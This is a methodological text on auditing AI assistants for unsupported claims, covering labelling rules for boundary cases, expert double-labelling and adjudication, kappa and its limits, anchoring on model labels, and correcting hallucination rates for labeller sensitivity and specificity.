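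*SemanticCite* (2025), which describes a tool for checking citations, gives a more extreme example. The claim is that vitamin D prevents all cases of osteoporosis, but the source describes "varying degrees of effectiveness". *SemanticCite* classifies the claim as uncertain, although under the rule above it is plainly unsupported. The rule would also overturn a label from Thakur and colleagues. Their example answer says that "some partners" reportedly took advantage of Taylor Swift's naivety, but the excerpt they print describes only one partner. They treat full support as the correct label and partial support as a mistake.

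The "according to" test has a weakness when the source gives an opinion. Suppose a restaurant critic writes that a café serves the best fish soup in the city, and the answer states this as a fact. The claim passes because "According to the review, the café serves the best fish soup in the city" is accurate. But the test adds the attribution that the answer left out, and a user who sees only the answer may not realise that it repeats one person's taste. The rule could require answers to attribute anything the source presents as an opinion.

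An answer can also mislead by what it leaves out. Suppose a source reads, "The drug relieved pain in most patients, but the researchers ended the trial early because of liver damage," and the answer reports only the pain relief. Every word of the answer is supported, but a patient who relied on it could be harmed. No short answer can include everything in its sources, so one possible rule is to fail the claim if the same source contains a qualification that would probably change the user's decision. Experts must still judge what would change a decision, and careful experts will sometimes disagree.

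### Missing, misplaced, outdated and conflicting evidence

An answer about cooking in the mountains mentions that water boils at a lower temperature at high altitude. The retrieved recipe gives longer cooking times but no reason for them. Few users would want a citation for the physics, and counting such claims as unsupported would make a sensible answer look unreliable. An exemption for common knowledge should cover only what the intended user would already know, because what is common knowledge to a tax lawyer may be new to the client. It should never cover a specific date, name or amount.

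Sometimes a claim is true and one of the retrieved documents supports it, but the answer links to a different one. The claim is still supported in the sense used here, but a user who follows the link won't find the evidence. The auditor can label the claim as supported and record the citation error separately. Magesh and colleagues use the category "misgrounded" for legal answers whose citations do not support them.

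If a council's page gives the parking fee as £30 and the council has since raised it, the claim that parking costs £30 is supported but incorrect, like the free entry in the library example. An expert may be reluctant to label it supported, since the assistant chose the page, but can record the outdated source separately. If the page instead says "£30 for 2023" and the user asks in 2026, the same claim is unsupported. Under the definition, the claim is about the fee at the time of the answer, and a fee for 2023 is not evidence of the fee three years later. The claim should therefore keep any date limit the source gives.

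Sources may also conflict. If a regulator's letter says that a drug is approved for early-stage disease and an older health blog says that it is not, a labeller could defend either label for an answer that says the drug is approved. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) requires such answers to say which source takes which position, and does not accept a general remark that online information is inconsistent. That standard may be too strict for a support label when one source has clearly replaced another. Labellers could instead mark the claim as supported if the sources themselves show which one is current or authoritative, and otherwise require the answer to mention the conflict.

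### When labellers apply different criteria

These rules are of little use if some labellers judge support and others judge correctness. Definitions of hallucination often combine the two. *HaluNet* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts an answer as hallucinated if it conflicts with, or isn't supported by, the context, a reference answer or factual knowledge. A labeller could fail a true claim because the context doesn't mention it, or pass it because factual knowledge supports it.

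Valjakka and colleagues measured how much the choice between two criteria for hallucination matters. The support criterion marks an answer as a hallucination if the reference lacks sufficient evidence for at least one of the answer's claims. The correctness criterion does so only if the reference contradicts a claim, or if a claim is specific enough to check and is false.

For example, if the question is what colour the sky is on a clear day and the reference answer is "Blue", then "Blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean" counts as correct but unsupported.

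The researchers took 300 questions from three public collections and had three small language models answer each one. One person labelled all 900 answers for correctness and found 401 hallucinations (44.6%). A second person labelled 300 of these answers and agreed on 90.3%. Seven language models then labelled the same answers, first with a prompt describing the support criterion, then with one describing the correctness criterion. The rates below follow from the published error counts.

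| Automated judge | Marked as hallucinated, support prompt | Marked as hallucinated, correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.4% | 47.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 71.2% | 43.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 58.1% | 41.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 57.9% | 35.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 56.6% | 18.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49.1% | 44.1% |

With the correctness prompt, GPT-5.4's rate fell by almost 39 points on the same answers, and the number of its labels that differed from the human ones fell from 385 to 123. The prompt was also longer and more structured, but the wording of the criterion seems to explain the change, because altering the structure alone made no detectable difference in a separate test with GPT-5-mini. The prompt did not help every judge equally; Llama-3-8B missed 260 of the 401 hallucinations with it.

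The support prompt told the judges to ignore outside knowledge and mark any claim that the reference didn't support. GPT-5.4 appears to have applied this literally, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have left true but unsupported claims unmarked. Nobody labelled the answers by hand for support, so there is no way to tell which judge applied the criterion more accurately.

Valjakka and colleagues used short reference answers, often just a name or a phrase, rather than retrieved documents. Retrieved pages contain far more information, so fewer true details would be missing from them, and changing the criterion would probably change the rate less. The result does not mean that correctness is the better criterion for an audit of retrieved sources, but it is a good reason not to ask labellers simply to mark "hallucinations".

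### How boundary cases change the gap

In the invented comparison of assistants A and B, experts marked 30 of A's 200 answers and 20 of B's as unsupported. Suppose they then tag the boundary cases, meaning answers that careful experts could label either way because the rule does not settle them. A has 18 clear failures and 22 boundary cases, while B has 11 clear failures and 19 boundary cases.

| How the experts label boundary cases | A | B | Gap (A − B) | 95% interval |
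|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported for both | 20% | 15% | 5 points | −2.4 to 12.4 |
| Supported for both | 9% | 5.5% | 3.5 points | −1.6 to 8.6 |
| Supported for A, unsupported for B | 9% | 15% | −6 points | −12.3 to 0.3 |
| Unsupported for A, supported for B | 20% | 5.5% | 14.5 points | 8.1 to 20.9 |

Each assistant's rate more than doubles from the lenient rule to the strict one. The gap between the assistants changes much less, and A remains worse as long as both are labelled under the same rule. If a lenient expert labels A and a strict expert labels B, B appears worse. With the experts swapped, the measured gap is 14.5 points and its interval excludes zero, but most of that gap comes from the difference between the experts, which the interval does not show.

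Even when both assistants are graded by the same rule, the choice of rule can change which one does worse. Suppose that A's boundary cases are 14 dropped hedges and 8 pieces of common knowledge, and B's are 3 dropped hedges and 16 pieces of common knowledge. If dropped hedges count as failures and common knowledge does not, A has 32 failures and B has 14, a gap of 9 points. With the opposite rule, A has 26 and B has 27, so B is slightly worse. Both results fall outside the range of 3.5 to 5 points suggested by the all-or-nothing rules.

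In Cochran's comparison, which system does better depends on whether partly supported claims count as failures. On the scorer's labels, 15.2% of the retrieval system's cited claims were unsupported or contradicted, compared with 7.5% of the wiki system's. Counting partly supported claims as failures too raises the rates to 46.2% for the retrieval system and 58.5% for the wiki system.

The scorer's strictness probably explains much of the reversal. The scorer labelled 40 of 100 sampled claims as partial in its first run, while two people using the same definitions labelled 10 and 3 that way. Both systems had full support for 78% of claims under one person's labels, and the wiki system was ahead by 8 points under the other's.

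### A stricter rulebook or a range

Writing more rules for boundary cases mainly helps when labellers disagree because their instructions are incomplete. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) describes this as one of three sources of disagreement, along with ambiguous text and differences in the labellers' knowledge or understanding of the task.

Some evidence suggests that precise rules make labels more consistent. Cochran's two human labellers agreed on whether a claim had full support in 94 of 100 cases. When two automated judges scored whole answers in the same study, their scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 on a criterion they could apply by counting, but 0.04 on a general score for how well an answer was grounded in its sources. Rashkin and colleagues had their labellers collect difficult cases, ruled on them, and added the recurring ones to the instructions. A project lead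 spot-checked the labels for news summaries, and the share approved rose from 67% to 100% over the first four rounds, though practice may explain part of the rise.

Labellers can agree with each other and still apply a rule that experts would reject. Two of the researchers on the same project labelled 50 summaries and 50 conversational answers. Pairs of trained labellers agreed with each other on whether a text was supported 89% of the time for both kinds of text, but the labellers agreed with the researchers on 86% of the summaries and 78% of the conversational answers. Most of the disagreements were about vague text, which the researchers tended to judge more strictly.

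An auditor can instead report the disagreement by marking boundary cases "either option acceptable", as the two researchers did with some examples, and publishing a strict and a lenient rate. For A, that would give a range of 9% to 20%, which shows the disagreement but isn't much help to a buyer who needs a single number.

A distribution of expert judgements is more informative. If three of five experts call an answer unsupported, it counts as 0.6 of a failure. If A's 22 boundary cases average 0.6 and B's 19 average 0.4, the rates are 15.6% and 9.3%. These rates estimate how often a randomly chosen expert from the group would call an answer unsupported. Only the 41 boundary cases need all five experts, so the extra labelling work is moderate.

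The range should include only legitimate disagreement. Thakur and colleagues found that human judges sometimes chose "no support" because they had missed a statement in the middle or at the end of a passage. The auditor should correct such labelling errors. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), an adjudicator reviewed each disagreement between two clinical annotators and sorted it into one of five categories. These included equivalent answers, differences in the level of detail, and evidence or questions with more than one defensible reading. Only disagreements of the last type belong in the range.

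The two responses work best together. Rules for rounding, combined sources and misplaced citations are easy to settle in advance, and leaving them open would widen the range needlessly. Misleading omissions are better suited to several expert opinions. In either case, the auditor should publish the number of boundary cases of each kind for each assistant, so that a law firm concerned about dropped hedges but not about common knowledge can recalculate the gap under its own rules.

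## Running the labelling and measuring agreement

Rules for boundary cases help only if the experts apply them the same way to both assistants. An auditor can organise the labelling to limit how much one expert's mistakes or preferences affect the results, and can then measure how often the experts agree. The table shows the steps for an invented audit in which two experts label 200 answers from each of two assistants, at half an hour per answer.

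| Step | What it catches | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule | Experts who use different criteria | 16 |
| Training on 20 answers | Experts who misread the rule | 20 |
| Pilot on 30 new answers | Cases the rule does not cover | 30 |
| Hiding the assistant's name | Bias for or against a company | Almost none |
| Two independent labels for all 400 answers | Slips by one expert | 400 |
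| Adjudicating 32 disagreements | Wrong labels among the disputed answers | 16 |
| Relabelling 20 early answers | Experts who grow stricter or more lenient | 20 |

The whole procedure takes about 500 hours, compared with 200 if one expert labelled each answer once. Most of the extra time goes on the second label.

### Rule, training and pilot

A written rule is easier to apply if it includes worked examples. Chen and colleagues included them in the guidelines for TRIVIA+, their collection of labelled answers to questions about documents. In one example, the article says that someone called Docter defended the making of a fifth *Toy Story* film, and the answer calls him Pete Docter, Pixar's chief creative officer. Labellers could look up general terms but not facts about particular people, so the expected label is "not mentioned". They also had to highlight the phrases in the article that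 justified each label, which lets an adjudicator see at once if one labeller overlooked a passage.

To train the experts, the auditor has them label answers that already have agreed labels and discuss each one they get wrong. Chen and colleagues gave 18 labellers two rounds of training with detailed feedback, but afterwards a single labeller was still right only about 77% of the time.

In the pilot, the experts independently label new answers. If they disagree because the rule doesn't cover a case, the auditor extends the rule and leaves the pilot answers out of the results, because the experts labelled them under an older version. A pilot can also supply test items. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had crowdworkers tag conversation excerpts by theme. Each later worker's task included two hidden checks, drawn from excerpts on which nearly all the pilot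 workers had agreed. Workers failed 11.6% of these checks. Experts would presumably do better, but hidden checks take little effort and can reveal someone who has stopped reading carefully.

### Hiding which assistant wrote the answer

An expert who expects assistant A to be unreliable may search its answers harder for mistakes. To prevent this, someone who does no labelling should remove names and logos, put all citations into one format and shuffle the answers. Each citation must stay attached to the same claim, or the reformatting could change a label. Each expert should also label both assistants' answers to a question, so that a strict expert is equally strict with both.

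Experts may still recognise an assistant by its style, for example if it always ends with a list of tips. The auditor can test for this by asking them to guess the source of each answer after labelling it. Over 400 answers, an expert guessing at random would usually be right 45% to 55% of the time. If an expert is right 80% of the time, the disguise has failed, and the auditor should say so when publishing the gap.

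### Double labelling, adjudication and drift

Two experts then label every answer without seeing each other's labels or discussing them. Chen and colleagues used a different design for part of TRIVIA+. They started with two labels, added two more if those differed, and added another two if there was still no clear majority. If experts disagree on 8% of answers, the first extra pair adds only 8% to the number of labels. For the rest of the data, the team removed several weak labellers and collected three labels each time. It identified the weak labellers with the Dawid–Skene model, which estimates each person's error rates from the pattern of agreement, without needing the correct labels.

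Ren and colleagues also saved time by having three people label only the first 200 conversations. One of the three labelled the other 200 alone. Nobody checked those labels for mistakes, and the published agreement describes only the first 200.

A third expert should settle the disagreements, ideally after reading the answer and its sources but before seeing the two labels. A majority vote is simpler, but it can overrule the one labeller who found the relevant passage. In *HalluTruthQA-4K*, Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026) had two research assistants review four subject experts' labels for 4,000 Arabic questions and answers. Disputed cases went back to the expert responsible for that subject, who was therefore deciding a dispute they were part of. The team rightly calculated agreement before settling the disputes, since the final labels no longer contain any disagreement.

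Experts can also change their standards over several weeks. If they label all of A's answers in March and all of B's in April, and become stricter in between, B will look worse than it is. Mixing the two assistants' answers throughout the labelling prevents this. To detect drift, the auditor can put 20 answers from the first week back into the pile for the last week and compare the labels. Even five changed labels can suggest drift if all five go from supported to unsupported, because random slips that were equally likely in either direction would all go the same way only about 6% of the time.

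### Calculating kappa

Suppose two experts have each labelled the same 200 answers.

| | Expert 2: unsupported | Expert 2: supported |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1: unsupported | 14 | 8 |
| Expert 1: supported | 8 | 170 |

They agree on 184 of the 200 answers, so raw agreement is 92%. Much of this could arise by chance. Each expert marks 22 answers, or 11%, as unsupported. If they handed out those labels at random, both would choose "unsupported" for 0.11 × 0.11 = 1.2% of answers and "supported" for 0.89 × 0.89 = 79.2%, so they would agree on 80.4%. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the experts achieve:

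kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) = 0.59

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The estimate is imprecise because only 30 answers were marked as unsupported by one or both experts. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.8.

Agreement can also be calculated for each label. The experts used "unsupported" 44 times, 28 of them on the 14 answers that both gave that label. Agreement on "unsupported" is therefore 28/44, or 64%, compared with 96% on "supported". When one expert finds an answer unsupported, there is only a 64% chance that the other does too. This is the more worrying figure for an audit of hallucinations, and it can't be seen from the raw agreement of 92%.

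Raw agreement looks good whenever errors are rare, because most answers are easy to mark as supported. If one expert marked all 200 answers as supported without reading them and a careful colleague marked 22 as unsupported, they would agree on 178 answers (89%), but kappa would be zero.

Kappa has a different weakness, which is that it depends on how common the errors are. Suppose that each expert catches 80% of the unsupported answers and wrongly marks 3% of the supported ones, and that their mistakes are independent. The same two experts would then produce these results on three different assistants:

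| Answers that are truly unsupported | Raw agreement | Kappa | Agreement on "unsupported" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94% | 0.27 | 30% |
| 10% | 92% | 0.56 | 61% |
| 40% | 84% | 0.64 | 76% |

As errors become rarer, raw agreement rises and kappa falls, even if the experts label equally well. When there are few real errors, false alarms make up a larger share of the answers marked as unsupported, and the two experts rarely raise a false alarm on the same answer. A low kappa in an audit of a very reliable assistant may therefore be weak evidence of poor labelling. Kappa also depends on the number of labels to choose from. An auditor should publish the full table of counts so that readers can calculate any of these measures.

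### Why published agreement varies so much

Published values of kappa for hallucination labels range from under 0.5 to almost 1. The highest come from *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026), a competition to detect hallucinations in Arabic answers. Some studies use Fleiss' kappa, a version for three or more labellers.

| Data | What the labellers worked from | Labelling design | Kappa |
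|---|---|---|---|
| TRIVIA+ (Chen and colleagues) | Documents of up to 94,000 characters | Three independent votes | 0.46 |
| Real user conversations (Ren and colleagues) | The conversation, with no verified answer | Three independent labels | 0.59 |
| HalluScoring 2026 (Alansari and colleagues) | A verified answer with evidence | Two labellers | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| HalluTruthQA-4K (Bekhouche and colleagues) | A verified answer | Review of an expert's label | 0.92 |

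A verified answer probably explains much of the difference, because the labeller can compare two short texts instead of searching a long document. One question in the competition asks what year the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University, and the model's reply is "In the year 1945". According to the verified answer, he graduated from the University of Damascus in 1945, so the reply counts as a hallucination. A labeller who had to research the question might have confirmed the year and missed the false premise.

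But the studies also differ in other ways. The competition's organisers chose questions that consistently made models hallucinate, so errors were common, which avoided the low kappa that rare errors can produce. In HalluTruthQA-4K the answers averaged only about 30 words, and the reviewers checked existing labels instead of labelling from scratch, which may have made them more likely to agree. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, selected cases in which one model's answer shared few words with the reference answer, and some of these may have been unusually hard to judge. Isolating the effect of a verified answer would require the same people to label the same answers with and without it, which none of the four teams did.

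The same kappa can correspond to different levels of agreement. Kappa was 0.59 both for real conversations and in the 200-answer example, but hallucinations were more common in the real conversations, at 31.4% of answers. At that rate, a kappa of 0.59 implies raw agreement of about 82%, compared with 92% in the example. Ren and colleagues also report an average F1 score of 0.738 between pairs of labellers. This appears to be agreement on the "hallucination" label, which would make it 74%, compared with 64% in the example.

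Agreement also tends to fall as the labels become more detailed. In HalluTruthQA-4K, kappa was 0.92 for whether an answer contained a hallucination, 0.86 for five broad types of error and 0.80 for 22 narrow ones. For example, reviewers had to distinguish a claim linked to the wrong citation from a statement attributed to the wrong source. A breakdown by error type is therefore likely to be less reliable than the overall hallucination rate.

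An audit of a deployed assistant usually resembles TRIVIA+ more than the competition, because the sources are long and nobody has written a verified answer. In such an audit, a kappa around 0.5 means that a single expert's label is weak evidence about any one answer, but it doesn't prove that the labelling was careless.

### When people edit a model's label

Showing experts a language model's label before they choose their own can raise agreement, but it may do so by making them less independent. Thakur and colleagues studied systems entered in TREC 2024, a research evaluation run by the US standards institute NIST. Their human judges labelled the 6,742 pairs of sentence and passage described earlier from scratch, and labelled another 4,165 after seeing GPT-4o's label.

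| | From scratch | Editing GPT-4o's label |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | 22 | 14 |
| Same label (full, partial or no support) | 56% | 72% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Same label if partial support counts as a failure | 74% | 82% |

The last two rows follow from the breakdown in *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), a shorter paper on the same study. The two conditions covered different topics, so some of the increase could come from easier material. It is also unclear how much of the rest is improvement, because a judge who sees GPT-4o's label may notice a sentence they would have missed or may accept a label that looks plausible.

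Another person re-examined 537 disagreements from both conditions to find out which label was right. In the from-scratch condition, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time, with the original judge 31%, and with neither 18%. This suggests that the original judges made many of the mistakes. However, it is one person's opinion, and because the review covered only disagreements, it could not detect mistakes that the judges and GPT-4o shared. A second model, Llama 3.1, agreed with GPT-4o more often than the human reviewer did, but two models may share the same tendencies. Both chose "partial support" for about half of the disputed pairs.

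The human judges and GPT-4o ranked the 45 systems similarly, despite their modest agreement on single labels. In the from-scratch condition, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.88 to 0.89 depending on the score, meaning they put about 94% of pairs of systems in the same order. Rankings can agree better than single labels because a judge's strictness affects all systems, and many random mistakes average out over hundreds of sentences. The correlation was lower in the editing condition, at 0.79 to 0.82, even though more individual labels matched. The lower correlation may be due to fewer topics.

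Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, found the same pattern a year later with another model, GPT-OSS 120B. Its overall ranking of systems was close to the human one, but scores on individual topics varied more. An auditor comparing two close competitors can't rely much on similar rankings across dozens of systems, because close pairs are the most likely to swap places.

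### Anchoring

People who see a suggested answer before deciding tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Schroeder and colleagues tested this with 410 crowdworkers, some of whom saw theme labels suggested by a language model. These workers moved strongly towards the model's suggestions and felt more confident, but they were no faster. The model also scored higher when the researchers graded it against the assisted labels.

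The themes were open to interpretation, so anchoring may be weaker when experts check a claim against a text. But the TREC judges sometimes made mistakes because they hadn't read the passage carefully, and a plausible label on the screen gives people another reason to skim.

The evidence is mixed on whether showing annotators a model's labels saves time. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people labelled emotions in short texts. Without the model's labels they took about 50% longer and agreed slightly less, so the team let them see the labels for the rest of the work. The comparison used only 40 texts, too few to rule out substantial anchoring on the model's labels.

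A safer procedure is to show the model's label only after the expert has recorded one, as *WhoSaidIt* (2026) did when labelling what texts reveal about their writers. The model still helped by finding cases that people had overlooked. In an audit, the expert could recheck a label whenever the model disagrees, and the auditor could keep both the original and the revised label. Kappa should be calculated from the original labels. This procedure loses most of the time saving, but it keeps the experts' labels independent enough to test the model against them later.

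### Agreement is not accuracy

Two experts can agree and both be wrong. They may both miss the same sentence at the end of a long document, or share a professional habit, such as reading "may reduce" as "reduces". Similarly, two lay checkers could both have passed the legal answer about *Arturo D.*, which would have counted as perfect agreement.

Two judges with the same background knowledge could also easily make the same mistake. One TREC judge gave the label "full support" to a sentence about Taylor Swift dating Harry Styles soon after a break-up, although the cited passage did not support it. Thakur and colleagues suspect that judges in such cases rely on what they remember about the topic.

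In the training results for TRIVIA+, single labellers were right about 77% of the time, and when two agreed, their label was right 89% of the time. If the labellers' mistakes had been independent, two people with 77% accuracy would have been right about 92% of the time when they agreed on a choice between two labels, and more often still with the four labels that TRIVIA+ used. The observed 89% suggests that some of the material misled several people in the same way.

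Adjudication cannot find these mistakes if the adjudicator sees only disagreements. The auditor should therefore also give the third expert a random sample of the answers that both experts passed, mixed in with the disputed ones. This sample needs to be fairly large. In the 200-answer example, both experts marked 170 answers as supported. If the third expert rechecked 30 of them and found no problem, up to 14 of the 170 could still plausibly be unsupported, which is as many as the two experts found between them. Rechecking 100 would take about 50 hours and, if the third expert found no problem, would lower that limit to three.

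## How labelling errors distort a rate and a gap

Rechecking a random sample of answers catches individual mistakes and lets the auditor estimate how often the labellers miss an unsupported answer and how often they mark a supported one as unsupported. Sensitivity is the share of truly unsupported answers that they mark as unsupported, and specificity is the share of truly supported answers that they mark as supported. An auditor cannot work out either figure from kappa, which measures only agreement.

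### From the true rate to the observed rate

Take 1,000 answers, of which 100 are truly unsupported, and labellers with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95. They catch 85 of the 100 unsupported answers and wrongly mark 45 of the 900 supported ones. They therefore report 130 unsupported answers, and a true rate of 10% appears as 13%. For any true rate p:

observed rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

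With p = 15%, this gives 0.85 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.85 = 17%.

Both observed rates are too high because supported answers far outnumber unsupported ones. The labellers wrongly mark only 5% of the supported answers, but that is more answers than the 15% of unsupported ones they miss. Of the 130 marked answers, 45 are actually supported, so if an auditor published the marked answers as examples of unsupported ones, roughly a third of the examples would be wrong.

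With these labellers, misses and false alarms balance at a true rate of 25%, and above that the observed rate is too low. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive this crossover for automated judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. A rate can be close to the truth even when many labels are wrong. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checks whether recommended items exist in a catalogue, an automated judge made 24 mistakes, but 8 went in one direction and 16 in the other, so the measured rate changed by only 4 points.

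### Equal errors shrink the gap

If the labellers are equally accurate on assistants A and B, whose true rates are 15% and 10%, the observed rates are 17% and 13%. The true gap of 5 points appears as 4. Subtracting one observed rate from the other gives the general rule:

observed gap = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true gap

The multiplier, known as Youden's index, is 0.8 here. It is 1 for perfect labellers and 0 for labellers who mark answers at random, which would hide any gap. If labellers do better than chance and have the same error rates for both assistants, their errors make a real gap harder to detect, but on average don't reverse it or create one. An audit can therefore overstate how often each assistant fails and still understate the difference between them.

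### Unequal errors create a gap from nothing

Now suppose that both assistants have a true rate of 10% and that sensitivity is 0.85 for both, but specificity is 0.95 for A's answers and 0.90 for B's.

- A: 0.85 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 13%
- B: 0.85 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 17.5%

The audit shows a 4.5-point gap between two equally good assistants, larger than the 4-point gap that the real difference produced. Unequal errors can also hide a real difference. If A's true rate were 15%, it would appear as 17%, and A would look slightly better than B despite failing 50% more often.

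When most answers are supported, differences in specificity distort the gap more than differences in sensitivity. At a true rate of 10%, a 5-point difference in specificity moves the gap by 4.5 points, while the same difference in sensitivity moves it by half a point.

A larger sample does not remove this bias. With 200 answers from each assistant, the 95% interval for the false gap runs from about −2.5 to 11.5 points, so a cautious auditor would not report a difference. With 2,000 answers from each, it runs from 2.3 to 6.7 points, and the false gap looks real. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* notes that, in general, systematic errors would remain even in an infinitely large study.

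*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) reports a gap that depended heavily on the labels. Six language models answered questions about invented cities, films and scientists, then received a follow-up message. One version neutrally asked the model to reconsider, and another expressed confidence in the model's knowledge. According to an automatic scorer, the rate of unsupported claims was 9.3 points higher after the confident version. When a separate language model labelled the same 300 pairs of answers, the gap was 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero.

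The scorer's labels had matched that model's on 92% of answers in a balanced check, but the scorer's false-alarm rate ranged from 3% to 33% across six kinds of prompt. Each rate was based on 38 answers or fewer, so some of the spread could be chance. The two labelling methods give different results for the gap, and because no human labelled the answers, this comparison doesn't establish which is right.

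### What can make the errors unequal

Answer length alone could produce the two specificities in the example. Suppose a labeller wrongly rejects one supported claim in 200, and these mistakes are independent. A fully supported answer then has about a 5% chance of being wrongly flagged if it contains ten claims, and about a 10% chance if it contains twenty. Specificity would be about 0.95 for an assistant that writes ten-claim answers and 0.90 for one that writes twenty-claim answers, even though the labeller's error rate per claim is the same for both.

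Valjakka and colleagues found that answer length strongly affected an automated judge. They took about 140 answers that two people had accepted and cut each down to its core, which reduced the average length from 48 words to 16. The judge rejected 53% of the original answers and 23% of the shortened ones. Some of the rejections may have been right about support, since the people had labelled correctness, but the extra detail clearly led to more rejections.

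Long answers can also lower sensitivity, because a tired expert may overlook one wrong date. Long sources can lead to labelling errors too. In TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues found that an automated judge's F1 score, which falls with both misses and false alarms, dropped from 0.71 for documents under 1,000 characters to 0.62 for those over 5,000. An assistant that retrieves long reports may therefore get less accurate labels than one that retrieves short pages.

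A confident style can make labellers less suspicious. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to write either assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers found factual errors in 2.2% of the assertive answers and 7.1% of the cautious ones. The researchers labelled a subset themselves and found errors in 24.6% and 12.5% respectively, which reverses the order. Even if the crowdworkers raised no false alarms, these figures imply that they caught only roughly 9% of the assertive answers that contained errors and 57% of the cautious ones. Experts who check every claim against a source should do much better, but they may still read a confident answer less critically.

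The evidence on citations is less direct, because it concerns what readers prefer or trust. In *Search Arena* (2025), irrelevant citations made an answer more appealing to users, almost as much as supporting citations did. But voters in *SciArena* (2025), which compares answers about scientific literature, preferred correctly attributed citations, and participants in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) trusted answers less when the citations were random. A labeller might still check a claim less thoroughly if three links follow it.

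Labelling errors can also vary by language. An expert who reads Spanish less fluently than English may miss more errors in Spanish answers, or reject a faithful translation of an English source. To allow for differences between languages, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) corrected each language's hallucination rate using the detector's accuracy in that language.

Hiding the assistants' names doesn't prevent any of this, because the cause is in the text. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, describes an automated judge that reversed a nine-point gap between two customer-service agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the official score did not count.

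### The Rogan–Gladen correction

An auditor who knows the labellers' sensitivity and specificity can solve the formula for the observed rate to recover the true one:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The correction is named after Rogan and Gladen, who published it for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). In the example with equal errors, it gives (0.17 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.80 = 15% for A and (0.13 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.80 = 10% for B. In the example with unequal errors, using B's own specificity of 0.90 gives (0.175 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.75 = 10%, which matches A's corrected rate and removes the false gap.

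The auditor should estimate the labelling error rates separately for each assistant. If the auditor used the average specificity of 0.925 for both, A's corrected rate would be 7.1% and B's 12.9%, so the false gap would grow from 4.5 to 5.8 points. This happens because the correction divides the gap by a number below 1, which restores a gap that equal error rates have shrunk but also enlarges one that unequal error rates have created.

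In real data, applying the same judge error rates to different systems can distort the measured gap between them. When Li corrected automated labels for new versions of coding agents using the judge's error rates on the old versions, the error in the measured difference rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two language models on biology questions and found that a shared correction could make the worse model appear better with high confidence.

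### When the check sample is small

In practice the auditor estimates sensitivity and specificity from a check sample, i.e. answers on which a careful panel has settled the true label. If n is the number of answers in the main sample, m the number of truly unsupported answers in the check sample and r the number of truly supported ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

[observed × (1 − observed) / n + p² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / m + (1 − p)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / r] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

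The first term is ordinary sampling error, and the other two come from the check sample. Suppose the auditor has 200 labelled answers from each assistant, plus a separate check sample of 100 answers for each. In each check sample, the labellers caught 17 of 20 unsupported answers and passed 76 of 80 supported ones.

| What the auditor knows about the labels | A's rate: 95% interval | Gap: 95% interval |
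|---|---|---|
| They are perfect | 10.1% to 19.9% | −1.5 to 11.5 points |
| They have errors at exactly known rates | 8.5% to 21.5% | −3.7 to 13.7 points |
| They have errors at rates estimated from the check samples | 6.2% to 23.8% | −7.0 to 17.0 points |

The estimated gap is 5 points in every row, but the last interval is almost twice as wide as the first. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, criticise the common practice of treating estimated error rates as known. Here, that would mean reporting the middle row when the last one applies.

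Uncertainty about specificity contributes more than uncertainty about sensitivity here, although the check sample has four times as many supported answers as unsupported ones. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing a check sample between the two, A's would have about three supported answers for every unsupported one.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. Correcting for the test's errors lowers the rate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 points, mostly because the estimate of its specificity came from only 32 people without HIV. Crayton had a similar problem with 48 checked answers per prompt. The correction reduced one gap from 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7.

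The correction can also give impossible values. The corrected rate is negative when the observed rate is below the false-alarm rate, 1 − specificity. If labellers mark 4% of answers as unsupported and the estimated specificity is 0.95, the corrected rate is −1.25%. It exceeds 100% when the observed rate is higher than the sensitivity, and the formula is undefined when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1.

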